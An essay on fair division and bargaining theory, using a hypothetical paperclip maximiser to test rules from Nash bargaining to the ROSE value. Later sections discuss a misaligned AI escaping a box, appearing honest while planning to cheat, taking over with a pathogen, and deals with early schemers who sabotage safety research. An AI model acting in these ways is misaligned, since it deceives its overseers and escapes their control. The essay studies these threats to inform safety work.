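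Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, report that earlier bargaining studies generally found lower offers and fewer refusals when one side lacked information. In their experiment, 374 people played 30 rounds as buyers or sellers. Each buyer made one take-it-or-leave-it offer for a good that was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30. They measured how far the buyer's share of the gain exceeded the seller's, counting refusals and splits that favoured the seller as zero. Over the last ten rounds, this gap averaged 10 percentage points when both sides knew the value and the cost, about 20 when only one side knew both, and 25 when neither did. Buyers who valued the good at 90 took advantage of uninformed sellers by bidding as if they valued it at 70.

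Sellers were also more willing to accept a bad split if the buyer couldn't have known it was bad, which suggests that some refusals are meant to punish the proposer. Cooper and Kagel describe other evidence for this. In an experiment by Blount, people were willing to accept less when they knew a computer had picked the offer at random. Ochs and Roth studied games in which a player who refused an offer could propose another split. In 81% of cases, the new proposal would have given that player less money than the offer they had just turned down, so they were giving up money to avoid an unequal split.

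A paperclip maximiser has no such motive. If it expected never to deal with humans again, and nobody else would hear of its choice, it would take one crate of paperclips over none, however many units humans kept. It might refuse a small offer to build a reputation that would bring it more paperclips later, but not because the offer was insulting. It also wouldn't make a generous offer out of kindness. Human proposers are only partly different. When Forsythe and colleagues took away the responder's power to refuse, the most common offer fell from half the money to nothing, although some people still gave half.

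People also become less likely to reject unequal offers as the sums grow. Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games with stakes that differed by a factor of a thousand, and encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20% of the money, and responders rejected only one offer out of 24. Laboratory bargaining over a few dollars may therefore be a poor guide to what humans would accept if billions of lives depended on the deal.

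### Grapefruit and avocados

In *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people what a just division would be. Unlike bargainers, these respondents had nothing to gain from the division. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination.

Respondents chose how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. In a second version, the men differ in their tastes. Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third, the milligram figures are what each man believes about the fruit's vitamin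 content, and nobody knows the truth. The table shows how many respondents chose each division.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% | 51% |
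| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If both men get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule picks the last row, and so does an equal-budget market. An equal-matter rule that counted fruit would pick it too, since each man gets twelve. This division was the most popular answer when the question was about tastes, but almost nobody chose it when the question was about needs. In the needs version, most people preferred to give Jones 8 grapefruit, which provides each man with 800 milligrams of the vitamin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same division, because 800 milligrams is two thirds of the most that either man could get.

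A bargaining rule must treat the needs and tastes versions alike because their numbers are identical. The respondents used information that the rule leaves out. The rule also leaves out information in the store case.

The match with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution disappeared when the researchers changed Smith's metabolism so that he got only 20 milligrams from each fruit. For a scale-free rule, this is only a change of unit, so the division under both rules stays the same. But 82% of a new group of 146 people gave Jones only 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 400 milligrams. Only 7% chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

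People would compensate Smith only up to a point. When he got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, giving both of them equal vitamins would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38% of 52 people chose that. People were even less willing to compensate him for his tastes. When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, 6% of 102 people gave him more fruit to make up for it, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Most people seem to think that a poor metabolism entitles someone to a larger share but a weak liking for fruit doesn't.

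Even if each problem were labelled as one of needs or tastes, the rules still wouldn't fully match people's choices. In another version, both men still had medical needs, but for different vitamins. Smith needed only the vitamin in avocados. Jones needed the vitamin in grapefruit, plus some of the avocado vitamin to absorb it. The possible pairs of benefits were the same as in the first version, so the utility graphs would be identical. Yet only 37% of 110 people equalised the benefits, compared with 82% before, while 38% chose Nash's solution, up from 2%. That solution gives Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith can't use, and each man 6 avocados. It may have appealed to people because it gives each man half of the only fruit they both want.

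The answers about beliefs are a reason not to trust every intuition about equality. About half of the respondents gave each man what he would regard as 800 milligrams of the vitamin, although the two men's beliefs can't both be true. A group of 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it, gave similar answers. People are evidently attracted to equal numbers even when the numbers don't measure the same thing. Dividing the store so that humans get 318 units and Clippy gets 318 crates may look fair for the same reason.

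Yaari and Bar-Hillel think that we have to test a theory of justice against moral intuitions, much as we test other theories against evidence, but they accept that at some point we may have to keep the theory and reject the intuition. A majority of 82% therefore doesn't prove that a division is fair. They also have no evidence that their respondents, mostly young Israelis, would divide real fruit the same way.

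The survey always gave Jones and Smith the same kind of claim. For humans and Clippy, it would have been most useful to ask about a case where Jones had a need and Smith had only a taste. It also isn't obvious whether Clippy's desire for paperclips is a need or a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, and doubt that we can say which this is. Clippy is like a sculptor who cares only about the sculptures, since it doesn't need paperclips to stay alive but wants nothing else.

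## How much should power count?

In most of the examples so far, both sides get nothing if the talks fail. Suppose instead that the store has no locks and either side can fight for it. Each side's *fallback*, which is what it can expect without an agreement, then depends on how strong it is. Armstrong's Mutual Worth rule built power into the scale for comparing gains. The two standard bargaining rules include power through the disagreement point, which is the pair of fallbacks.

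### Half of what peace saves

In the single-resource example, suppose a fight over the 100 tonnes would destroy 20 and the winner would take the other 80. If the odds are even, fighting would get each side 40 tonnes on average. An agreement saves the 20 tonnes, and Nash's rule splits them equally, so each side ends up with 50. If Clippy would win 80% of the time, fighting would get it 64 tonnes on average and humans 16. Each side still gets 10 of the saved tonnes, so Clippy ends up with 74 and humans with 26.

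If each side values every tonne equally, each gets its fallback plus half of what peace saves. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same split here, because the most either side could gain is everything that peace saves.

| Clippy's chance of winning | Tonnes a fight would destroy | Humans' fallback | Clippy's fallback | Nash split (humans, Clippy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50, 50 |
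| 80% | 20 | 16 | 64 | 26, 74 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 95 | 2.5, 97.5 |

In the last row, humans have no fallback, and their whole share is half of the 5 tonnes that Clippy would lose by fighting.

The formula gives the weaker side an odd incentive to make a fight more destructive. Suppose Clippy would still win 80% of the time, but the fight would destroy 60 tonnes instead of 20. The fallbacks drop to 8 tonnes for humans and 32 for Clippy, and humans get 38 tonnes instead of 26. If the fight would destroy everything, each side gets 50. Because strength is worth less when there is less to win, humans have a reason to rig the store with explosives before the talks begin.

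Power also limits what a fair-minded arbitrator can do. With an 80% chance of winning, Clippy would rather fight than accept less than 64 tonnes, so it would reject an equal split. Both sides prefer peace if humans get between 16 and 36 tonnes. An arbitrator who cared only about equality would give humans 36. Nash's rule gives them 26, because it starts from what each side could expect from fighting and equally divides only the 20 tonnes that fighting would destroy. The argument for this is that neither side can save those 20 tonnes without the other. But Clippy already gets 64 tonnes because of its strength, and it isn't obvious why it should also get half of the rest.

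Each side's aversion to the risk of fighting also affects the split. If the value humans get from matter grows as the square root of the amount, a 50% chance of 80 tonnes is worth as much to them as 20 tonnes for certain. Nash's rule then gives them about 38.5 tonnes, even though the two sides are equally strong.

Power matters much less in the two-stock example. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of each material and Clippy would win 80% of the time. Humans can then expect 104 units from fighting, and Clippy can expect 224 crates. The largest product of gains is still at the bend, (500, 300), the same point as when each side held a key. Even if Clippy were sure to win, Nash's rule would give (350, 315), which leaves humans 35 of the 50 tonnes of organic matter. Clippy would gain little by using its strength to take more, because it gets so little out of organic matter.

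### Compromise between rivals

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies this reasoning to groups with opposed values. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. The two groups are racing to control an AI that would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each group scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0.

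If the two are equally strong, each can expect 50 from the race. They can do better by agreeing to remove, say, 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that ecologists care about least. That might be worth about 60 to each group. To find an exact bargain, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists score *w*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *w*²/100. With even odds, Nash's rule then gives about 61 to the welfarists and 63 to the ecologists. If the ecologists would win 80% of the time, they can expect 80 without a deal and the welfarists 20. Tomasik puts the bargain in that case at around 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists, so the ecologists still gain 8 and the welfarists 14.

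Tomasik accepts that weighting by power conflicts with the idea that everyone deserves an equal say, but thinks "there seems no way around it". People may count every creature equally in their own values, but a faction that could expect 80 from fighting won't settle for 50. He measures power by a faction's chance of winning, which depends on how it might grow as well as its current strength. Concern for wild animals has few supporters today, so he would be wary of settling early for small concessions. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a start-up, and notes that holding out can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that two years later.

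Bargaining power also depends on what each side can do for the other. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests that two thirds of the resources should go to paperclips. But suppose staples can hold paperclips inside them, and not the other way round. The staple maximiser can then offer to include some paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources. Suppose they have 100 tonnes, a fight would destroy nothing, and each tonne of staples can hold half a tonne's worth of paperclips without reducing the number of staples. Nash's rule gives the staple maximiser 50 tonnes, and the paperclip maximiser gets as many paperclips as 75 tonnes would make. The weaker side gets half of the matter because it can help the stronger side without giving up any staples.

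Agents sometimes fight even when deals like these are available. Bull seals fight over harems, for example, although two equally matched bulls could split 100 cows and avoid injury. One of Tomasik's explanations is that the sides may disagree about who would win. In the single-resource example, suppose humans believe they have an even chance and Clippy believes it would win 80% of the time. Fighting would destroy 20 of the 100 tonnes, so humans demand at least 40 tonnes and Clippy demands at least 64. These demands add up to 104 tonnes, so they fight. Some agents may also prefer to gamble, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. If an agent's value grows as the square of its matter, it would need about 71 tonnes for certain to give up an even chance of all 100.

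His argument is strongest as a prediction. It shows that no deal will hold if it gives a strong side less than its fallback, but not that the fallback is a fair place to start. The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from bargaining among people who may be indifferent to one another, didn't let his bargainers start from what they could get by preying on each other. If we rule out fighting in the single-resource example, neither side can claim any of the material alone, and they get 50 tonnes each. But Clippy could expect 64 tonnes from a fight, and nothing in its goals gives it a reason to accept 50. Whether anyone owes the powerless a share is a separate moral question.

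### Making the other side's fallback worse

For two sides that can make transfers to each other, *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) states the formula in a form that shows the value of threats. If the total available is *σ* and the fallbacks are *D*₁ and *D*₂, the first side gets (*σ* + *D*₁ − *D*₂)/2. Because only the gap between the fallbacks affects this share, lowering the other side's fallback by a tonne gains the first side half a tonne, as much as raising its own by a tonne.

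Suppose humans and Clippy are equally strong, with fallbacks of 40 tonnes each. Clippy then plants a bomb that would destroy 20 tonnes of the humans' fallback if the talks failed. The split moves from 50–50 to 40–60 in Clippy's favour, although the bomb never goes off. Clippy still gains from the threat if the bomb would also lower its own fallback to 30 tonnes, since it would then get 55.

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the problem for the *CoCo value*, a rule that splits gains in this way after each side has picked the fallback that helps it most. If one side discovers something it can do at no cost that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it. This gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt everyone else.

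A similar worry came up in a discussion of how rival AIs might merge instead of fighting. One participant thought that a friendly AI should make concessions to a paperclip maximiser for peace if it would lose more in a war. Another objected that this would encourage the maximiser to arm. In the single-resource example, with 20 tonnes at risk, a side gains 8 tonnes by raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points, so it would spend nearly that much on the weapons to do so. If both sides arm equally, the odds stay the same and the tonnes they spent are wasted. The first participant replied that sufficiently clever AIs needn't build the weapons, because each would take the other's ability to build them into account. That avoids the waste, but the side better at building weapons still gets more of the resource because of that ability.

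The CoCo value follows from a short list of conditions, and Diffractor thinks we should give up the condition that having more options never hurts a player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then fits a wheel, your opponent can insist that you take a turn at swerving, so the extra option leaves you worse off. Similarly, it can make sense to pay someone whom bad luck has left with no choice but to hurt you, but refuse to pay someone who could choose not to.

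This suggests taking a fallback seriously only if the other side would still want to carry it out after talks had failed. Clippy would fight for the store, because an 80% chance of winning makes fighting worth 64 tonnes to it. It wouldn't set off a bomb that left it 10 tonnes worse off. Diffractor proposes using only fallbacks in which each side is doing the best it can for itself, given what the other is doing, and then splitting the savings equally. Many pairs of fallbacks can meet that condition, though, and it isn't clear how to choose a fair one. A commenter also objected that an agent free to choose its policy could commit itself to driving straight, so the threat to do so isn't absurd.

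*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests a different fallback, in which each party gets the best it could secure if the others responded with whichever Pareto-optimal actions were worst for it. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008), the fallback is a coin toss, and the winner picks any deal it likes, except that it can't hurt the loser for no benefit to itself. In the two-stock example, the toss gives an average of (325, 175), and Nash's rule then gives (500, 300) again. Strength doesn't affect the toss, but somebody has to make a stronger side accept it.

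### The ROSE value

The *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction) was the next proposal in the series that criticised the CoCo value. It starts with the case where the sides can pay each other, in this example with tonnes of material.

In the simplest case, Clippy decides what to do and humans can only offer it part of their share. Clippy's favourite plan would bring it 41 tonnes and humans 10. A second plan would bring Clippy 30 and humans 60, a much larger total. Humans therefore offer Clippy just enough to make it choose the second plan, slightly over 11 tonnes, which leaves Clippy with about 41 and humans with about 49.

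Suppose Clippy also has a spiteful plan that would gain it 35 tonnes and make humans lose 45. Under the CoCo value, Clippy would make this plan its fallback and get 85 of the 90 tonnes available. Under the ROSE value, the spiteful plan changes nothing, because Clippy would never choose it for its own sake.

In this simple case, the ROSE payment is the only one that meets five conditions:

- Each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
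- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- The sides don't waste anything.
- The side that acts never loses by having more options.
- Weapons that only destroy the other side's utility make no difference.

When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations. In one, Clippy moves first. It commits to an action and gives humans just enough to make them choose the response that is best for the two sides together, assuming they would otherwise do whatever suited them best. Humans then offer to switch to the best plan overall, guaranteeing Clippy what it was going to get and keeping the rest. In the other, the roles are reversed. Each side gets half of the largest total, plus or minus half the difference between what the two could extract by moving first. This difference replaces the gap between fallbacks in the threat formula.

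A weapon doesn't help Clippy extract more. Suppose Clippy can press a button that destroys 50 tonnes' worth of human value, whatever humans do. Pressing it lowers both the best humans could do for themselves and the combined total by 50. Clippy can extract the difference between the two, which stays the same. The proposal includes a proof that the values don't change for any number of players, however powerful the buttons are, provided that pressing a button does the presser no harm and works whatever the victim does.

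A version of ROSE for bargaining without payments has a similar property. Suppose that humans and Clippy both get nothing if they fail to agree on how to share the 100 tonnes. Clippy then builds a machine that, if the talks fail, will do humans as much harm as 100 tonnes would do them good. Nash's rule now gives Clippy all 100 tonnes, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives humans 33. The ROSE version still gives each side 50, because the most Clippy could demand was already all 100 tonnes, and the machine doesn't change that.

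This protects humans more against cruelty than against strength. Every ROSE bargain is at least as good for both sides as a coin toss in which the winner takes as much as it can without making the loser walk away. If Clippy has an 80% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 tonnes, humans would get 36 tonnes if they won the toss and 16 if they lost. That averages 26 tonnes, which is also what the ROSE bargain gives them. Clippy's strength still counts because it changes what each side can credibly demand.

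A commenter objected that the rule treats honest traders badly. Bob has baked a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent. The commenter suggested that he should phone her before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01. If she had only an even chance of wanting bread, she could promise $2.02 for the occasions when she did. This covers Bob's costs, but he never makes more than a cent of profit on average, however much Alice loves bread. The rule treats Bob's refusal to hand over the loaf much like Clippy's refusal to put its weapon away, since neither refusal benefits the side that makes it. Most people would want to distinguish between withholding help and threatening harm. (When both sides have to agree before anything happens, the version without payments still splits the gain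 equally, as with the merchant's shirt.)

The ROSE value's inventor concedes that it isn't immune to threats. The proof covers weapons that do the same damage whatever the victim does, but a side can also make conditional threats. Clippy might arrange for every human response to end in disaster except the one that gives it what it wants. The amount Clippy can extract this way is proportional to how much the threat could benefit Clippy, not to how much it could harm humans. If a threat could make Clippy $10 better off and humans $100 worse off, humans would pay about $10 to avoid it. If both sides became expert at this, the result would be roughly an even mixture of the outcomes in which each side wins outright. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the two sides would still have to bargain over which one to use. In the comments, the inventor reported finding a different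 rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### When one side can take everything

If Clippy is sure to win a fight, humans can't get more from a bargain than Clippy would lose by fighting, however well they negotiate. In the last row of the table, that limit is 5 tonnes. The same reasoning would apply to humanity as a whole. One writer on trade with a hostile AI points out that the AI might be able to wipe people out, perhaps with a pathogen, using far fewer resources than it would need to feed and house them. Any bargain it offered could then be too small to keep everyone alive.

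Some people have hoped that a paperclip maximiser would leave humans a share anyway because of how it makes decisions. An agent that follows a *logical decision theory* takes into account that others may predict its choice and act on their predictions. Two such agents that understand each other can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. On this view, a maximiser that had won might honour a bargain that humans would have wanted to make with it.

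A critic of this hope replies that such agents cooperate only because it gets them more of what they want. They defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever they do. Clippy would share with humans only if that led to more paperclips than keeping everything.

Suppose humans have Clippy in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The critic expects Clippy to hack its way out, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can't. Once Clippy is free, nobody can force it to hand over half the universe, so keeping its word benefits it only if humans would have refused to release a Clippy that was going to cheat. Suppose they look at its code, see an even chance that it will keep its word, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than what they would get from the next AI. They would then release a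 dishonest Clippy as readily as an honest one, because they can't tell the two apart, and the dishonest one would get twice as many paperclips.

The bargain works only if humans can tell what Clippy will do long after its release. Clippy has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a stronger reason to appear honest when it isn't. Humans would also have to check that it had understood how they wanted to use their half of the universe. The critic thinks that people who could do all this could probably build an AI that shared their values, and wouldn't need the bargain. If they did want to trade, they could offer far less than half. They could store Clippy on a disk unless it designed a new AI that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans want. If it refused, they could ask another AI. Competition can also hurt humans, since another AI about to be released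 might offer Clippy better terms.

Promising Clippy a future reward doesn't solve the problem. Humans could say that if they survive, they will run many copies of Clippy and give the copies 1% of the universe for behaving well. Clippy wouldn't know whether it was the original or a copy. But if it cares about the total number of paperclips, good behaviour gets it half the universe plus 1%, while betrayal gets it everything. Humans could threaten to punish the copies instead, but the critic doubts that Clippy would respond, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them.

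Other readers accepted this argument for large shares but not for tiny ones. One thought it still somewhat likely that an AI with alien goals would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. A millionth of the 100-tonne stock would be 100 grams. But the critic estimates that a single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so even a trillionth of the reachable universe would be roughly a trillion star systems.

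By the same figure, it might be worth honouring a bargain in return for one star system even if the bargain had only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being real, so Clippy would have to be surer than that before it kept everything. The critic thinks it could be, because it would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide and could study in detail how humans had made their decision.

Humanity could also get a share because someone else gave Clippy something in return. Clippy might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would give it paperclips for the scans. The critic accepts this possibility but attributes it to the aliens' kindness rather than Clippy's decision theory. Some physicists think that reality contains many branching versions of our world, and one reader suggested that humans who had built a friendly AI in their branch might buy a share for humans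 in others. The critic guessed that this wouldn't be worth the transaction costs, because those humans could spend the same resources on what they valued in their own branch. They would also struggle to know what to offer, since the AIs in other branches might want paperclips, gold obelisks or anything else. The disagreement over tiny shares depends largely on such guesses about distant buyers. The reader who defended tiny shares also warned that an AI willing to give humanity a trillionth share might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over.

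### Giving the weaker side something to sell

Recent work on deals with AI systems looks at an earlier stage, when a misaligned AI can't be sure of winning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts with a paperclip maximiser that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, humans have to offer it more than half the universe, and it may not believe such an offer. An AI that gets less and less value from additional resources would settle for a much smaller offer. In one example, the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and gives humans a 51% chance of paying as promised. At the level of risk aversion that Forethought uses for illustration, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, which is about 10 cents a day when spread over time. The method fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid, so it wouldn't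 restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

Even an AI with goals as unlimited as Clippy's might accept a deal if it were weak enough. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable successors to replace them. These AIs could still offer to reveal that they are misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security holes that a later AI might use. Suppose this help would raise humanity's chance of keeping control from 50% to 60%. On average, the two sides would then have an extra tenth of the future to share. Half of that would be worth more to the AI than anything it could expect to seize.

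Humans also have to make their side of the bargain believable. Redwood Research suggests paying into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and holding most of the money until people can check whether the AI kept its word. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to help AIs tell when a company is making a sincere offer. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* distinguishes whether humans can bind themselves from whether doing so would motivate an AI to be safe and useful. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that neither has to rely on a promise the other might be strong enough to break later.

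## What if the two sides disagree about what is fair?

Suppose humans sincerely think each side should get half of the two-stock store by weight, which gives (550, 200), while Clippy has settled on Nash's rule, which gives (500, 300). They agree that humans should get all the organic matter and Clippy at least 100 tonnes of metal, so they disagree only about the other 50 tonnes. But if neither will turn its key for less than it thinks fair, the store stays locked and both get nothing.

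The two sides will probably disagree about what is fair. Human theorists still argue over whether independence or monotonicity is the better axiom, and there's no obvious reason to expect an alien to share our preference. In an online discussion of rules for sharing joint gains, one participant argued that the axioms already contain human values. For example, some rules include an axiom that gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. Plenty of humans would object to that, so an alien might too. A defender replied that this axiom is purely practical, because someone who contributes nothing has nothing to bargain with. If such players got a share, anyone could demand extra on behalf of a pet rock or a dead grandparent. This is a good defence of that axiom, but it doesn't help much with the others.

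The objector also pointed out that the two sides would have to bargain over the rules before they could bargain over the goods. Some agents might find this easier because they care how decisions get made. Aliens who value cooperation, for example, might prefer to share an asteroid even if they could take all of it by force. But Clippy ranks rules only by how many paperclips they lead to, so its "idea of fairness" can only be a policy about which deals to accept.

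### Unfair deals that cost both sides

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests a policy for dealing with agents who disagree about fairness. Yudkowsky imagines two agents that can read each other's source code and will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5. If both defect in every round, each gets 8 in total. If both cooperate in every round, each gets 12, which he treats as the fair deal.

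Suppose the other agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as you cooperate in all four. The result is (9, 14). You would get 9 instead of 8, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse. If other agents can see from your code that you would accept 9, they have no reason to offer you more.

Suppose the other agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) favours you. Accepting (11, 13) would reward agents for having ideas of fairness that suit them. But Yudkowsky thinks you can safely accept (10, 11). The other agent then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got by accepting your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. It can safely accept the deal too, because you get 10 instead of the 11 you would have got by accepting its idea. Both of you still get more than 8.

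His general principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you think fair. Each side can list the deals it would accept, starting with the one it thinks fair. His example of such a list is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and so on. If the two lists have a deal in common, the two sides take it.

For the store, the lists might look like this:

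| Humans would accept | Clippy would accept |
| --- | --- |
| (550, 200) | (500, 300) |
| (530, 195) | (490, 260) |
| (510, 190) | (480, 220) |
| (490, 185) | (470, 180) |
| (470, 180) | |

Humans insist that Clippy gets 1 crate less for every 4 units they give up, and Clippy insists that humans get 1 unit less for every 4 crates it gives up. The lists meet at (470, 180), which leaves 3 tonnes of organic matter and 60 tonnes of metal in the store.

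Exaggerating would make things worse for humans. Suppose they claimed that (600, 100) was fair and conceded at the same rate. The lists would meet at (440, 60), so asking for 50 more units would leave humans with 30 fewer. They could do better against this Clippy by accepting (500, 300) at once. But if Clippy could see in advance that they would accept whatever it called fair, it would have a reason to claim that a split better for itself was fair.

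The lists don't require an exchange rate between human good and paperclips, because they compare each side's gain only with what that side would get from other deals. But they don't determine where either side's list should start. Yudkowsky leaves that open and asks readers to assume that some "magical" solution supplies the fair deal.

The policy also fails if the other side can make up its loss elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer of paperclips gets a lower, less fair price but is allowed to buy only half as many. This doesn't penalise the buyer if another seller makes the same offer, because the buyer can then get all the paperclips for less money.

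### Refusing some of the time

If one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other can decide at random whether to accept an offer it thinks is unfair. Suppose you think a fair deal would give each side $10, but the other side offers you $4 and would keep $15. If you accept with a probability of two thirds, the other side gets $10 on average, the same as from a fair offer. If you accept slightly less often, it gets less on average than it would have from a fair offer.

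You divide what the other side would get from a fair deal by what it would get from its offer, and accept with a probability just below the result. Small disagreements therefore rarely prevent a deal. If an even split of $12 is fair and the other side wants $7, you accept almost six times out of seven.

Larger disagreements can cause large losses. If Clippy offers (500, 300) and humans think (550, 200) is fair, humans should accept just under two thirds of the time. Clippy then gets about 200 crates on average, and humans get about 333 units, compared with the 470 they got by comparing lists. When humans refuse, both sides lose everything in the store, including the three quarters they never disagreed about.

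A policy like this makes sense only if the other side knows about it before making its offer. If humans can read Clippy's code first, for example, Clippy may get more crates by being an agent that sometimes refuses.

One critic asked why anyone would stop at a fair share. If your refusals influence what others offer you, you could refuse everything except a very good deal. A defender of the policy replied that a partner who reasons as you do will do the same, and if you both insist on $8 out of $10, you cannot reach a deal. The critic thought this reply relied too heavily on the partner reasoning as you do. If the partner had already committed to demanding $8, your refusals would only prevent a trade that helps you both. Clippy might reason as humans do despite having different goals, but humans would need to know this before relying on it.

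### When each side sets the other's share

Armstrong suggested a simpler method in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Each side names the deal it thinks is fair, then gets what the other side's deal would give it. If you say (12, 12) and the other agent says (11, 13), you get 11 and it gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the store, Clippy thinks humans should get 500 units and humans think Clippy should get 200 crates, so the result is (500, 200). Only the disputed 50 tonnes of metal go to waste. Armstrong argued that no other result could be better for both sides if neither may get more than the other thinks it deserves.

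A lottery can do the same for something that can't be divided. If humans think each side should have an even chance of getting a single block of material, and Clippy thinks its own chance should be 60%, then humans get a 40% chance and Clippy gets a 50% chance. The remaining 10% is the chance that nobody gets the block.

The problem is that what a side says no longer affects its own share. Humans get 500 units whether they say Clippy deserves 200 crates or none, so they could hurt Clippy without losing anything. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximise their own gain but, when two options are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate would always say the other side deserved nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, even a tiny penalty would stop this. Clippy isn't a pirate, because it doesn't care whether humans do well or badly, but it could still threaten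 to name a very low share for humans unless they named a higher one for it. Armstrong agreed that this was possible and thought every system had the same weakness.

The two methods differ only in how much each side penalises the other. If humans and Clippy each took off 1 for every 100 they gave up, instead of 1 for every 4, their lists would meet at about (499, 199.5), almost the same as Armstrong's result. Some commenters expected that clever agents that could read each other's code would move towards small penalties, since these waste less.

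Yudkowsky replied that the penalty has to be large enough to protect the system from pushovers. Suppose people meet in pairs to divide $20. Most think $10 each is fair, but a few pushovers will accept any split that leaves them at least $5. Under Armstrong's method, demanding $15 still gets you $10 from a fair-minded partner, and it gets you $15 from a pushover. So everyone has a reason to demand $15, and when two people who do this meet, each gets only $5. With a penalty of 1 for every 4, demanding $15 gets you only $8.33 from a fair-minded partner. Demanding $15 is then worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the people you meet are pushovers.

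### Agents trained on different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when agents follow different principles and have no plan for dealing with it. The paper calls this *normative disagreement*. In its simplest game, two players each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that wants the largest total will choose B, and one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose S, so both get nothing if they play each other.

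In a more complicated game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins, some of which they could only collect together. Collecting these every time gave the largest total but favoured one agent, so a more equal result meant letting the other agent sometimes collect coins alone. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total and others to avoid inequality as well. They scored each pair from 0, when cooperation failed, to 1, when the result was the best possible by one of the two principles.

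| First agent's principle | Second agent's principle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total | Largest total | 0.82 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | 0.95 |
| Less inequality | Largest total | 0.92 |
| Largest total | Less inequality | 0.12 |

The agents had different positions in the game, so it mattered which of them followed which principle. One mixed pairing did almost as well as the best matched pair, while the other nearly always failed. Part of the problem was that agents sometimes mistook a different principle for cheating and punished it.

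Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to another principle when they noticed a disagreement. Pairs with at least one flexible agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. But when a flexible agent met a rigid one, it followed the rigid agent's principle, so training an agent to be rigid could be advantageous. Yudkowsky's penalties are meant to discourage this kind of exploitation.

Humans and Clippy would also have to find an exchange rate between their gains, because both of these principles compare the two sides' gains or add them up. The researchers had one only because they had defined the agents' rewards themselves.

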